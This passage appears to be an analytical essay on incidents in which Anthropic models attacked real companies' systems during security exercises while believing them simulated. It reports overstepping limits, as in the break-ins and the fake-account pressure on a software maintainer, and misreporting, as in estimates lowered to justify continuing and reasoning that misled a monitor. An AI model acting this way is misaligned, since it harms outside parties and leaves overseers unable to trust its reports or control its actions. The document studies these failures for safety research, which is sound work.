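An internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, investigated the question much more carefully. Its practice target shut down automatically partway through the run, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) investigating whether this internet was real, and ran experiments. One certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and one reply arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the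 internet.

The model then mistook unrelated companies' machines for other contestants' practice targets and broke into one of them. About 600 actions after reaching its conclusion, it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

A complete replica of the internet is hard to rule out by observation, since a good copy would include the genuine certificate. But it should have been given a very low prior probability, because hardly anyone would copy the whole internet for one exercise.

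The fictional company in Opus 4.7's task had nearly the same name as an actual one. After failing to get into the practice system, the model found the actual company's website. It noted that the site was real and had real users, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. When the researchers interrupted copies of the run, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorized to access the system. When they asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

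This mistake was about what people had agreed to, and most value criteria depend on such facts. Opus 4.7 also estimated, on average, a 25% probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. An agent that took this estimate seriously would have asked someone or stopped.

The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally cut off its own target and recognized that the task had become impossible. It tried to end the run, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into an outsider's machine. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. In 1%, it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others.

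### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the models' false beliefs. The models had been misinformed, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which models don't reliably act as their makers intended. It was also encouraged that its most recent model, the internal one, had stopped when it realized its target was real.

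Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they said. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The internal model's decision to stop was also not typical of its behavior. When the researchers reran it from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If each further ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

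Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and employees. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an assessment for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's August risk report.

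### The same evidence, read with and without the task

If the models had simply lacked information, they should have judged the same evidence in the same way outside the run. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called new evidence a sign of the real internet only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the other 27%. Fresh instances of the internal model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% while it was investigating its surroundings.

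These comparisons don't prove bias on their own. The fresh instances saw the outputs without the preceding context, and a prompt that describes a simulation without internet access is evidence too. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation can explain away a few realistic details, but the evidence from such details should accumulate. If the prompt made a simulation a thousand times as likely as the real internet, ten independent outputs, each twice as likely on the real internet, would bring the odds to about even. The outputs in the run were not independent, and a very realistic exercise would also have produced many of them, but hundreds of outputs that look real should have moved Mythos 5 at least somewhat toward the truth.

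The researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose again to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the long record of the run. An earlier compaction had the opposite effect, so it is unclear how much the long record sustained the model's belief that its actions would not affect real systems.

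The answers also depended on things unrelated to whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

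In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so an agent that followed Bayes' rule would have had no reason to change its estimate. Mythos 5 did have a motive to lower it, because a lower estimate would help justify going ahead. Suppose that going ahead gains 1 in a simulation and loses 100 in the real world. At a 5% chance of reality, the expected value is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and going ahead makes sense only if the chance is below about 1%. Mythos 5 also defended going ahead by saying that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself.

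Descriptions of the model's internal activity are weak evidence for the same conclusion. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions included signs that those surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive. Some descriptions also characterized the model as "building a justification for continuing", but that could refer only to the text it was writing.

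The internal model may have been biased partly because it had no way to quit. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then quit within four turns in every rerun that started when its target went down. In another experiment, they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It left the real targets alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

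Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the record, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### Evidence that changed what a model said but not what it did

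The edited transcripts show which information made a difference to each model's behavior.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the systems were real | Said the target might be real in 88% instead of 11%, but left its test environment in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% |
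| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | Backed off in 0% instead of 5.5% |
| Internal model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the website in 67% instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Acted against the website in 23%, nearly always only reading |
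| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Acted against the website in 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior fits what it said. It already thought the company was real, so further proof of that didn't affect its behavior, but information about permission affected it a great deal. In the reruns without hints about permission, it raised the question itself only 1.5% of the time, even though it had everything it needed to do so.

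Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. In the first row of the table, it became far more likely to say that its target might be real, yet it acted as before. In one rerun, it noted that the registry looked real and wrote "proceeding regardless". In the original run, it responded five times to signs that its surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work whether or not they were, but never when that step was harmful.

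"Might be real" covers any probability from 1% to 99%, so the added signs may have only slightly raised the probability the model assigned to its surroundings being real. If its behavior changes only above some high threshold, that would explain why an explicit statement deterred it from the original route. But with stakes like those in the example above, an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain has set its threshold too high. So the model either gave too little weight to harming outsiders or didn't let its beliefs affect its plan as the expected-value rule requires.

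Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. Anthropic suspects that this kind of "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs other information, also contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence.

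The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in a separate incident in July, when it was testing Mythos 5 with internet access it had deliberately provided. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

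Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was especially prone to both behaviours.

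### How well models tell tests from real use

Models might make these mistakes because they are bad at recognizing tests. Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure this ability, in the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which.

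The measure was the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model was working as an agent.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found two weaknesses in that design. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1, then asked every other model the same ones. The scores also depended on which model had produced a transcript from real use, because conversations with Claude models look less like tests than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model is judging. The model that produced the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like these real transcripts seemed.

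The newer benchmark contains 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Each judging model gets up to five questions, which the researchers select from a list of 20 by trying them on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of the questions to which the model answers "test". Twelve models had AUROCs ranging from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

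These scores measure how well a model ranks transcripts, not whether it calls the right number of them tests. A model can have a high AUROC and still be too ready to believe that it is in a test. It could call almost every transcript a test, as long as it was more confident about the actual tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged transcripts from real use and called them tests in about half of their answers, though the questions may have inflated this share by bringing up the possibility.

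The base rate also matters. Suppose a model correctly recognizes 80% of tests and 80% of real runs, and one run in a hundred in a security laboratory accidentally reaches the real internet. A run that looks real to the model is still a test 96% of the time. A model in such a laboratory can therefore be right to think it is probably in a test, for much the same reason as in the simulation argument. But if going ahead gains 1 in a test and loses 100 in the real world, the 4% chance that the run is real is enough reason to stop.

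Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Both benchmarks also ask a model to judge a finished transcript. Anthropic's fresh instances were in a similar position, and they read the evidence much better than the instance pursuing the task. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model will use this ability during its own work.

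### Newer models in simulated incidents

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and tested several models in them. In the main scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

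Anthropic warns against reading too much into these rates. Another AI was trying to provoke harmful behavior, and a model that concluded it was in a simulation was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the newer models would recognize the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

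According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

A still newer model, Mythos 5.2, seems to take the possibility of a test into account more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

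Anthropic asks its models, in its guidelines, to "behave as if the consequences may be real", whether or not they think they are in a test. This avoids part of the problem, because a model that did so reliably would not have to work out whether its surroundings were real before deciding to leave outsiders alone.

### What the division of labor assumes away

The incidents involve three failures that are easy to confuse, because from outside they can all look like an agent that is wrong about its world:

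- **A mistaken belief.** The agent gives a high probability to a world that is not actual. A model that has just read that it has no internet access may reasonably take the first real website it finds for part of the exercise.
- **A belief bent by the task.** What the agent wants to do affects how it reads the evidence. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate from 5% when the researchers asked why it was continuing.
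- **A belief that does not guide action.** The agent recognizes a fact that should change its plan and carries on anyway. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 attacked people whom it described as real when asked.

In Bostrom's approach, the designers supply the value criterion V and the agent finds the facts. This allows for the agent's beliefs to be mistaken. The agent weighs the chance of being wrong by what is at stake, and it has a reason to look for more evidence.

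The formula rules out the other two failures by definition. The term P(*w* | E, *y*) depends on the agent's evidence and the action it is considering, but not on how convenient it would be if *w* were actual, so wishful thinking cannot affect the probabilities. The agent always performs the action with the highest expected value under those probabilities.

A trained language model has no such separation. One network interprets the evidence, pursues the task and chooses the action, and training shapes all of these abilities together. A more capable model may not correct a distorted belief, because it may also be better at explaining away contrary evidence. The theorems on learned world models don't rule out such a belief either, because a model in a capture-the-flag exercise earns reward for finding the flag whether or not it has correctly identified whose machine it is on.

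Training can reduce the bias. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that a model could not complete legitimately, in which it earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out when it trained the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8 in tests of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

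This result is encouraging, but if an agent weighs evidence fairly only after being trained to accept unwelcome answers, its designers have to supply that training as well as V. They also have to test the agent on questions whose answers they know, as Anthropic could do here because it knew that the internet was real.
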